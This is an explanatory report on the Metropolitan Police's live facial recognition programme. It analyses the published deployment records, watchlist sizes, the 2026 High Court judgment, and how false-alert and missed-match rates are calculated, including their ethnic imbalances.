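# The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition figures: deployments, watchlists, alerts and arrests

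## What the Met publishes and how its use has grown

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces on a live camera feed with a list of people the police are looking for. London's main police force, the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), tried it at Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and first used it operationally on 11 February 2020 in Stratford, east London. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Zoë Garbett (2026) says the Met uses LFR more often than any other UK police force. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using it. The Met publishes figures for each use, and both supporters and critics of LFR cite them.

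### From a face to a stop

A deployment is one operation at one place and time, with cameras on and officers nearby. Before it starts, the Met loads a watchlist, the set of face images to search for. As people walk past, the software turns each face into a biometric template, a set of numbers describing the facial features. It compares that template with the one for every watchlist image and calculates a similarity score for each pair. If a score reaches the threshold the Met has set beforehand, the system raises an alert. The Japanese company NEC makes the software, and the Swedish company Axis supplies the cameras.

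An alert only prompts officers to compare the camera image with the watchlist image. According to a Metropolitan Police leaflet, an officer at the scene decides whether to speak to the person. That conversation may lead to an arrest, a lesser step or no further action. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match, and blurs unmatched faces on the officers' screens.

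### The deployment records and the annual report

The Met's main publication is a plain table with one row per deployment. It has kept such tables since the start. In reply to an information request, it pointed to one "grid" for 2020 to 2022 and another from 2023 onwards. The current table, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has sixteen columns and 295 rows, dated from 6 January to 16 October 2026. The right-hand column below shows one complete row, for a deployment in Powis Street in Woolwich, south-east London.

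| Column | Meaning | Woolwich |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment location | Street or landmark | Powis St |
| Date | Day of the deployment | 24/09/26 |
| Duration | Length of the deployment | 5h 46m |
| LFR use case | Purpose under the Met's policy | Crime hotspot |
| Watchlist size | Images loaded | 18,462 |
| Minimum threshold setting | Score needed for an alert | 0.64 |
| Total alerts | All alerts raised | 13 |
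| True alerts, confirmed | The right person, as officers established | 12 |
| True alerts, unconfirmed | Apparently the right person, not established | 0 |
| False alerts, confirmed | The wrong person, as officers established | 1 |
| False alerts, unconfirmed | Apparently the wrong person, not established | 0 |
| False alert rate | False alerts divided by faces scanned | 0.006% |
| Outcome: arrest | Alerts that led to an arrest | 6 |
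| Outcome: other | Alerts that led to police action short of arrest | 2 |
| No action | Alerts after which police took no further step | 5 |
| Faces seen (estimate) | Faces the system processed | 15,938 |

Over nearly six hours, the system processed about 16,000 faces and generated thirteen alerts. Twelve were for the right person, and officers made six arrests. The three outcome columns add up to thirteen, so they include the false alert, but the row does not show which column it falls under. The table does not define "confirmed" and "unconfirmed", and the rows do not make the difference clear. When there is an unconfirmed true alert, the outcomes sometimes add up to the total number of alerts and sometimes to fewer.

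Staff evidently type the rows by hand. One row among those for the end of May 2026 is dated May 2025. Another, for Bromley on 29 September, lists seven alerts and four arrests but no true or false alerts. Such errors barely change yearly totals, but they mean two careful people can add up the same column and get slightly different answers.

The "faces seen" column needs more caution. The Met labels it an estimate but does not explain how it arrives at the number. Sixteen of the 21 figures for January 2026 divide exactly by 15, which would be very unlikely in a true count and suggests that someone multiplied up a sample or an average. The column can also include the same person more than once, because the system deletes unmatched templates immediately and cannot link a face to an earlier pass. A shop worker who goes out for lunch and comes back may count twice, and a commuter who passes the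 cameras in Croydon every other week counts each time.

This distinction is often lost in public discussion. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, said that the Met had scanned "over 3 million people" in a year. In the trade press, Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* similarly refers to "people" passing the cameras in a Croydon trial. The number of individual Londoners whose faces the Met has scanned is unknown and cannot be worked out from the published data.

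The second publication is an annual report, which the Met promised for September 2025 and released on 31 October. It covers the year from 11 September 2024, when the Met adopted its current LFR policy, to 10 September 2025. In that year the Met carried out 203 deployments across all 32 London boroughs, with 2,077 alerts, according to Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. Because the reporting year spans two calendar years, its totals do not match the calendar-year totals from the deployment records. On 19 November 2026, the 2025 report was still the only annual report listed on the Metropolitan Police web page on facial recognition.

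### Growth since 2020

Garbett counted the rows for each calendar year to the end of 2025. The table adds the 2026 record and yearly totals for faces scanned where they are available. For earlier years, Garbett plots a running total of faces scanned.

| Year | Deployments | One every … days | Faces scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 122 | – |
| 2021 | 0 | – | – |
| 2022 | 6 | 61 | – |
| 2023 | 23 | 16 | – |
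| 2024 | 180 | 2.0 | – |
| 2025 | 231 | 1.6 | more than 3 million |
| 2026, to 16 October | 295 | 1.0 | about 4.65 million |

Garbett thinks the blank year was probably due to the pandemic. Deployments rose almost eightfold in 2024. Percentage growth has been slower since then, but the growth is larger than it looks because the Met now often runs two deployments on the same day in different parts of the city. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that, after the annual report came out, the Met said it would increase the number of deployments each week. The 2026 rows show that increase.

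The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a press release of April 2026, puts the 2025 figure at more than three million faces "last year alone". The Met had already used the same round number for the reporting year that ended in September 2025, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Even so, the figure is clearly rising, as the running total from the rows for 2026 passes three million on 1 July.

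The number of faces scanned can change with location even when the number of deployments stays the same. The lowest count for a single deployment in the 2026 record is 1,699 faces, in Leytonstone on a Wednesday in August. The highest is 59,184, on Kensington Park Road on the August bank holiday, during Notting Hill Carnival. Eight deployments on that Monday and the Sunday before it account for about 293,000 faces, or 6% of the total for the year so far.

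The Met's records leave out facial recognition by anyone else, as Garbett points out. In September 2025, for example, Hammersmith and Fulham council said it was adding LFR to twenty of its own street cameras.

### Where the cameras go

By the end of 2025 the Met had deployed LFR in every London borough, though very unevenly. Garbett's borough counts range from 75 in Westminster, 55 in Croydon and 35 in Newham down to one in Barnet. (They add up to 447, four more than the yearly counts.) The same three boroughs also have the most deployments per resident, with Westminster far ahead at 37 per 100,000. This rate overstates Westminster's lead, since many people on the streets of central London live elsewhere.

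Campbell-Lange (2026), in *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’*, found that 34 deployments in Westminster in 2025 scanned more than one million faces. Westminster therefore had about one in seven of London's deployments that year, but roughly a third of the faces scanned. In 2026, North End, Croydon's main shopping street, appears most often, with 30 of the 295 rows. Use of the cameras is also spreading outwards, and two deployments in North Finchley have at least tripled Barnet's count.

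The Met's policy allows live facial recognition for five purposes: crime hotspots, missing-person hotspots, protecting critical infrastructure, protecting events, and acting on specific intelligence about where a wanted person is. Of the 295 rows for 2026, 280 are for crime hotspots and the other 15 are for events, mostly the bank holiday weekend and football matches.

So the definition of a hotspot determines where most Londoners encounter the cameras. The policy defines a hotspot as a small area, roughly 300 to 500 metres across, where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Officers may identify hotspots using crime data, intelligence or their own "operational experience as to future criminality". An officer ranked superintendent or above must normally approve the deployment as proportionate.

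Two features of this test matter for the argument about fairness. First, it compares places with their local command area rather than with London as a whole, so every part of the city has hotspots, including parts with little crime. Second, it determines which places are eligible but not how often the Met should return to each, so it can explain why a deployment in Barnet was permissible but not why Westminster had 75 deployments and Barnet had one.

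Garbett argues that the Met's choice of locations affects ethnic minorities most. Between 2020 and 2025 the Met deployed LFR 263 times in wards (the small districts that elect councillors) where the White share of residents is below the London average, and 180 times in other wards. In 2025 alone, the figures were 145 (63%) and 86 (37%). The trend is less clear for Black residents alone. Garbett earlier found that over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations, according to a London Assembly press release, while the South East Londoner put the 2025 share at almost half.

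In its annual report, the Met attributes demographic imbalances to the location of hotspots. Big Brother Watch replies that the problem lies in how the police use the technology as well as in the software. The ward figures show that the burden is uneven, but they cannot settle the disagreement because they do not account for crime rates and they describe a ward's residents, who may differ considerably from the people walking through it. Testing the Met's explanation would require the crime figures behind each choice of location, which the deployment records do not include.

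Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after a false alert, challenged the Met's live facial recognition (LFR) policy in the High Court. They argued that the Met could in practice pick "virtually any high footfall area in London", and their expert, Martin Utley, an operational researcher at University College London, submitted a mathematical analysis of the policy's criteria. In April 2026 the court dismissed the claim, rejecting the argument that the policy gives officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom they use LFR, as Local Government Lawyer reported. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, stressed that they were deciding whether the policy is clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had not asked them to decide whether the Met's use of LFR is proportionate, and the judges expressly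 left the merits of the technology to others.

### Who checks the Met

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of LFR, although the government consulted on a legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026. Local councils cannot veto deployments. Newham council voted in January 2023 against the Met using LFR in the borough, and by Garbett's count the Met has since deployed it there 31 times.

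City Hall has no control over deployments. In an April 2026 letter to Garbett, the Deputy Mayor for Policing and Crime, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, wrote that the mayor's policing office sends observers to the Met's facial recognition board and draws on advice from the London Policing Ethics Panel. The Deputy Mayor was satisfied with the Met's governance and cited the published deployment records as evidence of its transparency.

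The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the outside body with legal powers over personal data, postponed its audit of the Met at the force's request and published it on 20 November 2026, with a rating of "reasonable" and 29 recommendations. The rating does not verify the Met's published figures, so the public still depends on the force for their accuracy. The ICO (2025) described the first audit in its series on police forces, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, as covering how the forces govern the technology and protect personal information: staff training, how long they keep data, and their written assessments of privacy risks. The description does not mention recounting faces, alerts or arrests.

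### Static cameras in the West End

Most deployments have used cameras mounted on a van. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tried static cameras in Croydon, fixed to street furniture such as lamp posts, and in June 2026 it announced plans to bring them to the West End. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, static cameras work in the same way as those on a van, except that staff monitor the feeds remotely. The Met switches them on only during deployments, with officers on the street. Using static cameras in one district frees the vans for more deployments in others.

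The Met plans to have cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accuse the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation. Garbett had objected in February that without a large van parked in the street, passers-by are less likely to notice a deployment.

The deployment record does not show whether the new cameras are already in use. It lists five deployments at Marble Arch in 2026, four at Oxford Circus and four in Leicester Square, the latest of them on 15 October. But it has no column distinguishing static cameras from vans, so readers will not be able to tell which West End deployment was the first to use static cameras.

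## Who is on the watchlists and how large they are

A typical watchlist in 2026 holds nearly 18,000 face images. The Met publishes the size of every watchlist and detailed rules on whom it may list, but very little about who is on them.

### Who the Met may list

The rules depend on the purpose of the deployment. For crime hotspots, which account for nearly all deployments, the policy quoted by Holgate and Farbey allows five groups:

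- people the local police command is looking for, on reasonable suspicion of an offence of a type linked to that hotspot
- people the Met suspects of a serious crime, wherever they live
- people wanted by the courts
- people under court orders who could be arrested for breaking them, if the order relates to one of the hotspot's offence types
- offenders under Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements, the scheme for managing registered sex offenders and others who may endanger the public.

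The officer applying for the deployment must name the hotspot's main offence types, and the authorising officer must approve them. The approved types determine which local suspects and which people under court orders can go on the list. This filter is fairly coarse, since the eleven types include theft, violence, drugs, fraud, criminal damage and immigration offences. Garbett notes that in urgent cases an inspector can approve the deployment, and a superintendent then decides whether it continues.

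For events and critical infrastructure, the Met can also list anyone with a conviction or caution under terrorism law. It can add missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime to any watchlist if it has specific intelligence that they are likely to be nearby.

A person can be on a watchlist without being wanted for arrest. Someone who is obeying a court order still qualifies, because the test is whether they could be arrested if they broke it. An alert gives officers a chance to check whether they are complying. Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (2026) describes a case publicised by the Met in which officers found a man with a child, in breach of his Sexual Harm Prevention Order. Under the policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention.

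It is unclear how many people on the watchlists are wanted for arrest and how many are not. In 2023 a requester asked the Met how many people on each list were not wanted for arrest, why they were there and where the images came from. The Met replied, in *Freedom of information request reference no* 01.FOI.23.031597, with a link that it said would provide the information. The current deployment table has no column for any of these details.

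An annex to the policy sets rules for the images. In an earlier case about South Wales Police, however, judges held that the law lets police make reasonable use of anyone's photograph to prevent and detect crime, even if they do not want to arrest that person. The claimants in the 2026 case did not dispute this.

The Metropolitan Police creates each watchlist no more than 24 hours before the deployment. In June 2026 it said it deletes the list "immediately afterwards", though its policy requires deletion only as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours at most.

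### How large the lists are

The first two rows below come from evidence in the High Court case, including an analysis by a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The third comes from the Metropolitan Police table for 2026.

| Period | Smallest | Typical | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to December 2024 | about 10,000 | – | about 17,000 |
| 11 September 2024 to 10 May 2025 | 13,419 | 15,537 (mean) | 19,199 |
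| 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 14,874 | 17,899 (median) | 18,800 |

The periods overlap, and the list of 19,199 images must date from early 2025. The largest figure for 2026, for Piccadilly Circus on 7 April, is probably a typing error. The other list in use that day had 17,820 images, so 17,800 is more likely. The next largest list had 18,749 images and was for Notting Hill Carnival.

Garbett writes that watchlists have "consistently been bigger than the number of faces seen". She cites a five-hour deployment on 18 July 2024, when the watchlist had nearly 50 faces for every face scanned. Watchlists that year held at most about 17,000 images, so the cameras can have scanned only about 350 faces, an exceptionally low rate of little more than one a minute.

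Her general claim is true of most deployments but not all. In 2026, the list was larger than the number of faces scanned in 197 of the 295 rows and smaller in 98. Averages do not show this split. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the Met scanned about 13,100 faces per deployment, fewer than on the average list. In the reporting year to September 2025, it scanned just over three million faces across the 203 deployments reported by Jacques, an average of roughly 15,000 per deployment, which is close to the size of a typical list.

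The ratio of watchlist images to faces scanned depends mostly on how busy the street is. In Leytonstone on 5 August 2026, the watchlist had almost eleven images for every face scanned. At the busiest Carnival site, the watchlist was only 3% longer, but there was one image for every three faces scanned.

The share of a watchlist that the cameras find is a better guide to how closely the list fits its location. The Commission's statistician put average positive identifications at 0.06% of the list, or about nine people from a list of 15,500. The highest rate for any deployment was 0.16%. Most names will always go unmatched because police cannot know who will walk past on a given day, but a rate this low fits a search for people wanted across London better than a list tailored to one high street.

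### Are the lists "bespoke"?

The Met has long described its watchlists as tailored. In July 2023 Caroline Russell, another Green member of the London Assembly, received an official reply that each list comes from "a much wider pool" of wanted people and reflects the intelligence case, purpose and location of the deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* (2025) calls the lists "bespoke", and the force used the word again in June 2026, after Garbett had challenged the idea.

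Garbett bases her challenge on the size of the watchlists. She says nearly every list is larger than the one before, and infers that the Met keeps a base list and adds names to it. She compares the Met's method to a fishing trawler.

The 2026 rows support part of this. When the Met runs two hotspot deployments on the same day, the lists are almost the same length, however far apart the places are. On 6 January the list for Ilford in east London had 16,843 images and the one for Harrow in the north-west had 16,834. Nearly all such pairs differ by fewer than 70 images. If local suspects made up much of each list, the totals should vary more, because some parts of London have more suspects than others. Event lists follow different rules but are about the same length.

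The Met's watchlists shrink as well as grow. In January 2026, they got smaller in 11 of the 20 steps from one row to the next, and between 29 April and 1 May they shrank by about 400 images. Over the whole period they grew by about 10%, but with frequent dips, as one would expect if officers removed people they had arrested and added newly wanted ones.

Two lists of 18,000 could contain entirely different people, so size alone doesn't show whether the Met is using the same names. Under the rules, though, both accounts could be true. Serious suspects, people wanted by the courts and managed offenders can go on any hotspot list in London. If they make up most of the names, the Met could build a new "bespoke" list for every deployment and still include nearly the same people each time.

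The claimants in the High Court case noted that some lists in 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same size, and argued that the Met had used the same list in different places. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain this, but reached no conclusion because the claimants had not made it part of their formal case. Sizes also repeat in 2026, with 17,348 listed for 4 March, 14 April and twice for 3 June, although other lists had grown to nearly 17,800 by then. Given the other errors in the table, a copied figure is at least as likely an explanation as a list that someone failed to delete.

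### What is known about the people listed

In 2024 someone asked the Met to break down its ten most recent lists by age, gender and ethnicity. In *Freedom of information request reference no* 01.FOI.24.037413, the Met replied that it did not hold this information because it deletes the lists within 24 hours. It could, however, count people by age or ethnicity before deleting them. According to Garbett, the Met had promised to include a demographic analysis of the watchlists in its annual report.

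Big Brother Watch's investigations lead told the South East Londoner that the watchlist is "disproportionately targeted towards ethnic minorities", but the quoted remark includes no figures. Testing the claim would require the ethnic make-up of the lists and of everyone who meets the listing criteria, since a list that accurately reflects those criteria could still reproduce disparities in whom police suspect and courts convict.

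In December 2025 Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of the civil liberties group Liberty, reported that police forces had put hundreds of under-18s, some as young as 12, on facial recognition watchlists. The Met could not give a total, but according to Garbett, the figures it supplied showed an average of 105 under-18s per list. That is well under 1% of a typical list.

Garbett concludes that the Met may have listed thousands of children overall. This is possible, but it fits poorly with her argument about a base list. At 105 children per list, the 231 deployments in 2025 would produce about 24,000 entries, but if the same names recur from one list to the next, the number of individual children could be in the hundreds.

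The Met's policy allows children on watchlists, because its categories are based on suspected offences, warrants and court orders and have no minimum age. A 15-year-old wanted by a court qualifies just as an adult does. An annex guides officers on the added privacy concerns when LFR affects children, and the policy treats schools as sensitive locations. Garbett wants legislation to keep children off watchlists altogether.

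The Met's policy is that the watchlist for a "missing person hotspot" should include every missing person it is looking for. But Garbett found that the Met had never carried out a deployment of this kind, and officers told her in 2026 that there were no missing people on the watchlists.

### What the High Court decided

Human rights law lets police interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", which requires policies clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had failed this test because its policies did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One of the force's watchlist categories was "other persons where intelligence is required".

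Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy of September 2024 was little better. Their barrister said it did not stop the Met from putting someone who lived and offended in south-west London on the watchlist for a deployment in the north-east. The Met's barrister accepted that the rules for serious suspects, people wanted by the courts and managed offenders are not tied to location.

The judges still found the policy lawful. Offence types connect the other groups to the hotspot, the Met may use the cameras there only to find people on the list, and an officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate. The judges reasoned that, as long as a list could help locate some people, adding names with no connection to the area does not worsen the intrusion on innocent passers-by. They did not decide whether this is "an effective style of policing".

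That reasoning sets no obvious legal limit on the length of a watchlist, but it is weaker than it seems because a longer list raises the chance of a false alert.

The two sides disagreed about how much of London the policy covers. Utley first estimated that the Met could deploy LFR in 85% of its area, then 62% when he counted only roads and paths. In the Met's own model, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where the force could physically place cameras covered 7.6%. Utley's second estimate is not directly comparable with the Met's figures, since it appears to be a share of the road network and theirs a share of all land. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. In their view, the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is lawful or arbitrary.

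The judges also rejected the complaint that "operational experience" is too vague a basis for choosing a hotspot, because officers must still conclude that the area meets the crime-rate test. They accepted that a discriminatory policy would be unlawful, but said the claimants had barely argued the point.

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, told the Metropolitan Police press office that the judgment "confirms that we are deploying this technology responsibly and with care". The judgment does not confirm this, because the judges repeatedly declined to consider how the Met applies the policy. Rowley also said that fairness and accountability had been part of the design "from the beginning", but the judges examined only the 2024 policy. The Met had conceded that parts of the previous policy were unclear, and it paid Thompson a settlement when he withdrew his claim about that policy. Page (2026)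 argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

Carlo said in April 2026 that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (2026). In June the appeal was still at the planning stage, and Big Brother Watch was crowdfunding for it. The policy may change in the meantime, because the Metropolitan Police put it under annual review and expected to publish new documents by March 2026, with the existing ones remaining in force during the review. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, leaving them for a future case.

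## How false alerts are counted

In the year to 10 September 2025, the Met's cameras processed 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts. The force classed ten of those alerts as false. That is 0.0003% of faces (about one in 315,000) and 0.48% of alerts (about one in 208). Both rates are correct, but the second is about 1,500 times the first because there were far fewer alerts than faces.

### Which rate matters to whom

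The false alert rate per face tells a passer-by who is not on a watchlist how likely they are to set off a false alert by walking past the cameras once. An officer who has just received an alert, and the person the officer is about to approach, need the share of alerts that are false, because the millions of faces that raised no alert don't affect whether this one is right.

The Met emphasises the rate of false alerts per face scanned. This is the only error rate in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the press release for its annual report, which concludes that the technology "has proven both effective and accurate". The "false alert rate" column in the deployment table also divides by faces. Dividing by faces is a normal way to measure biometric software, and the result depends little on how many wanted people walk past.

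For the same reason, the rate per face cannot show whether alerts are worth acting on. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports on a pilot by a different force, the British Transport Police. Its cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false. False alerts were about 0.0003% of faces scanned, the same rate as the Met's, but 100% of alerts. A single alert proves little about the system, but it shows how far the two measures can differ.

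Both rates also depend on how officers classify alerts. Big Brother Watch says its observers have seen people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and that police sometimes recorded those alerts as true without further checks. If ten of the alerts that the Met counted as true in 2024–25 were false, both rates would double.

Sources give three different totals for false alerts. The annual report gives ten for its reporting year. In April 2026, Rowley told the Metropolitan Police press office that there had been twelve "last year", meaning 2025. The two periods overlap by more than eight months, so adding the totals could count some alerts twice. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, from January 2026, reports eight false identifications since the cameras' deployment, four of which led to a check. Eight cannot be the total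 since 2020, because the Met recorded ten in a single year. It may cover a shorter period, or it may be a garbled version of the annual report, in which eight of the people falsely flagged were Black and four were not stopped.

### The dispute in the trials

The Met and its critics were already using different measures during the trials of 2016 to 2019. For the University of Essex, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six of the ten trial deployments and analysed 42 alerts in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. Officers dismissed 16 alerts after looking at the images and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 alerts were wrong and eight were right.

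These results support several error rates:

| What counts as an error | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Officers dismissed the alert on seeing the images | 16 of 42 alerts | 38% |
| An identity check proved the alert wrong | 14 of 22 checks | 64% |
| Nobody verified the alert as correct | 34 of 42 alerts | 81% |

The press used the highest figure. ABC News reported that 81% of those flagged were innocent (Davies, 2019, *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*). The evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 34 people counted as innocent. Most of the 16 alerts that officers dismissed were probably false matches, but Fussey and Murray avoided the term "false positive" because those identities were unchecked. They wrote only of "verified" correct and incorrect matches.

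The Met divided the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned and got an error rate of about one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*. At that rate, most alerts will still be wrong if few of the people scanned are on the watchlist.

An early operational deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 followed the same pattern. The Verge's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week* reported that the system raised eight alerts, only one of them for a wanted person, whom officers arrested. The seven false alerts were 87.5% of alerts but 0.08% of the faces scanned, or about one in 1,200.

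### Why the false alert share fell

SW Londoner's *Live facial recognition* calculates from the deployment records that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure evidently comes from the eight alerts at Oxford Circus. In an undated count of all alerts since 2016, Big Brother Watch classed 150 of 175 (86%) as false. That count is a poor guide to the present system because 96 of the alerts in the trials came from one event, Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, when the Met was using an older algorithm.

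The share of alerts that were false fell mainly because false alerts became much rarer, though true alerts also became more common. Between Oxford Circus and the 2024–25 reporting year, false alerts fell from one in 1,200 faces to one in 315,000, a factor of about 250. True alerts rose from one in 8,600 faces to about one in 1,500, roughly a sixfold increase. Longer watchlists, which catch more wanted people, can therefore explain only a small part of the change.

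Better software explains some of the rest. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the Met's software in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). Earlier versions had wrongly flagged about 0.1% of faces when using watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The newer version wrongly flagged about 0.017% when using a watchlist of 10,000 at its default threshold of 0.60. Allowing for the longer list, the error rate for each comparison of a face with a watchlist image fell roughly twentyfold.

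The Met also usually sets a stricter threshold, 0.64, which removes more weak matches. Better images help too. The force introduced new cameras after December 2018, and it now builds its watchlists mainly from custody photographs because CCTV images are not accurate enough, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Mansfield notes that poor watchlist images tended to cause more false alerts in earlier deployments. No published figures separate the effects of software, threshold and image quality in the field.

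### What the laboratory test measured

The NPL recorded video alongside five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff. It sent 405 volunteers, mostly acting extras and some police cadets, through the crowd past the cameras. Because the researchers knew who the volunteers were and when they passed, they could count errors that police cannot detect in an ordinary deployment.

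The researchers later ran the video through the software with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody images, far larger than any the police used, so that rare errors would show up. They calculated the false-positive rate from about 4,000 passes by volunteers who were not on the list. In a second run, they added the volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and counted how often the system identified the volunteers.

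| Threshold | Listed volunteers found | False positives, 178,000 images | Estimate, 10,000 images | Estimate, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |

At a match threshold of 0.60, looser face-detection settings raised the share of people on the watchlist who were found to 89%. They also raised the false-positive rate for a watchlist of 10,000 images to 0.017%. The NPL uses these figures in its summary.

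The estimates for shorter lists are calculated from the tiny chance, *p*, that comparing a face with one watchlist image produces a false match. With *N* images, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is almost exactly *N* × *p* when *p* is very small. Doubling the list therefore doubles the expected number of false alerts, if the threshold and the mix of images stay the same. The Met's lists were all shorter than 10,000 images at the time of the test and now hold about 18,000, so the NPL's estimates for 10,000 are too low for current deployments by a factor of about 1.8.

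The Met's field rate of 0.0003% is far below most of the rates in the table. The threshold accounts for much of the gap. With watchlists of about 15,500 images, typical of 2024–25, the NPL's result at a threshold of 0.60 would imply nearly 700 false alerts among 3.15 million faces, and its result at 0.62 would imply about 140. The Met recorded ten false alerts, usually using a threshold of 0.64.

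The test was too small to predict the field rate at 0.64. An error that never occurs in 4,000 independent trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as three in 4,000. Scaled to the Met's lists and crowds, that rate would produce about 200 false alerts a year. This limit is optimistic because the trials were not independent. Each volunteer walked past about ten times, and some faces are unusually prone to false matches. Both false positives at 0.62 came from the same person. The street figures are therefore a more sensitive test of the false alert rate than the laboratory figures, provided officers classify the alerts correctly.

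### Missed matches

A missed match occurs when someone on the watchlist walks past and the system raises no alert. The deployment table has no column for missed matches, and the Met could not count them. The system deletes unmatched faces, within seconds according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023), and after that nobody can tell a wanted person the software missed from any other passer-by.

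Only a test with known people can measure how often the system misses someone on the watchlist. In the NPL's test, it missed 21% of the volunteers on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.64. If the rate were the same on the street, the 2,067 alerts that the Met counted as true in 2024–25 would imply about 550 misses.

The real number could well be higher. The NPL told volunteers not to look down at their phones near the cameras and compared them with photographs taken within a day or two, whereas custody images may be years old. The system also missed more people in crowds. On the busiest day, it found 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the cameras' view.

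A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed matches, and the Met's figures include only the first kind of error. A system that never raised an alert would have a false alert rate of zero. The 0.0003% figure is therefore evidence that the technology rarely flags the wrong person, but not that it is "effective".

### The ethnicity of people falsely flagged

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were Black. This figure is in the Met's annual report but not in its press release. According to the BBC, the report calls ten "a very small sample size" and says that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant". Big Brother Watch called the figure "disturbing".

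A result is conventionally called statistically significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Calculating that chance requires a baseline, which here is the share of Black people among those whose faces the cameras scanned. The passage that the BBC and Garbett quote from the annual report doesn't give a baseline or name a test.

The choice of baseline decides the answer. As an illustration, suppose each false alert is independent and equally likely to fall on anyone who passes. The binomial formula then gives the chance that eight or more out of ten would be Black:

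| Share of people passing who are Black | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's share in the 2021 census) | about 4 in a million |
| 30% | about 0.2% |
| 50% | about 5% |

On this calculation, the imbalance stops being significant only if at least about 49% of the people passing were Black. A two-sided test, which also checks for surprisingly few Black people, lowers that to about 44%. Both figures are more than three times London's average. About half of the deployments in 2024 and 2025 were in areas with above-average Black populations, but a share of 15% is enough to put an area above average. The system does not record the ethnicity of everyone it scans, so the true share is unknown, but the Met would need to explain why it would be as high as 44%.

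The Met may have used another baseline, such as the share of Black people among all alerts. If Black people make up a large part of a watchlist, it contains more similar faces for Black passers-by to be confused with, so they could face more false alerts even if the software compared every pair of faces equally well. Such a finding might show that the algorithm isn't biased, but Black Londoners would still face more of the errors.

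The Metropolitan Police defends the system by citing the NPL's finding that it is "accurate and balanced" at thresholds of 0.60 and above. Comer-Schwartz relied on the same test in the letter to Garbett, although the letter states that the technology "does lead to" significant bias, apparently because someone left out "not".

The test provides only limited reassurance that false positives don't differ by ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.64 there were no false positives, so groups could not be compared. At 0.60, six or seven volunteers had false positives, depending on the settings. All of them were Asian or Black, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. The NPL judged this imbalance not statistically significant, but with so few people only a very large difference would be. At 0.56 the imbalance was significant. Black volunteers made 29% of the passes but were 22 of the 33 people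 falsely matched.

Big Brother Watch (2023) said the test confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could reduce through their settings. The results at low thresholds support this for race but not for sex, as the NPL found no significant difference between men and women in false positives or in how often the system found them.

### What happens to people falsely flagged

In February 2024, the cameras outside London Bridge station triggered a false alert for Shaun Thompson, who was on his way home from a volunteering shift with Street Fathers, a group that tries to protect young people from knife crime. The watchlist image was of his brother, who was on bail for suspected grievous bodily harm, according to the judgment quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed* (2026).

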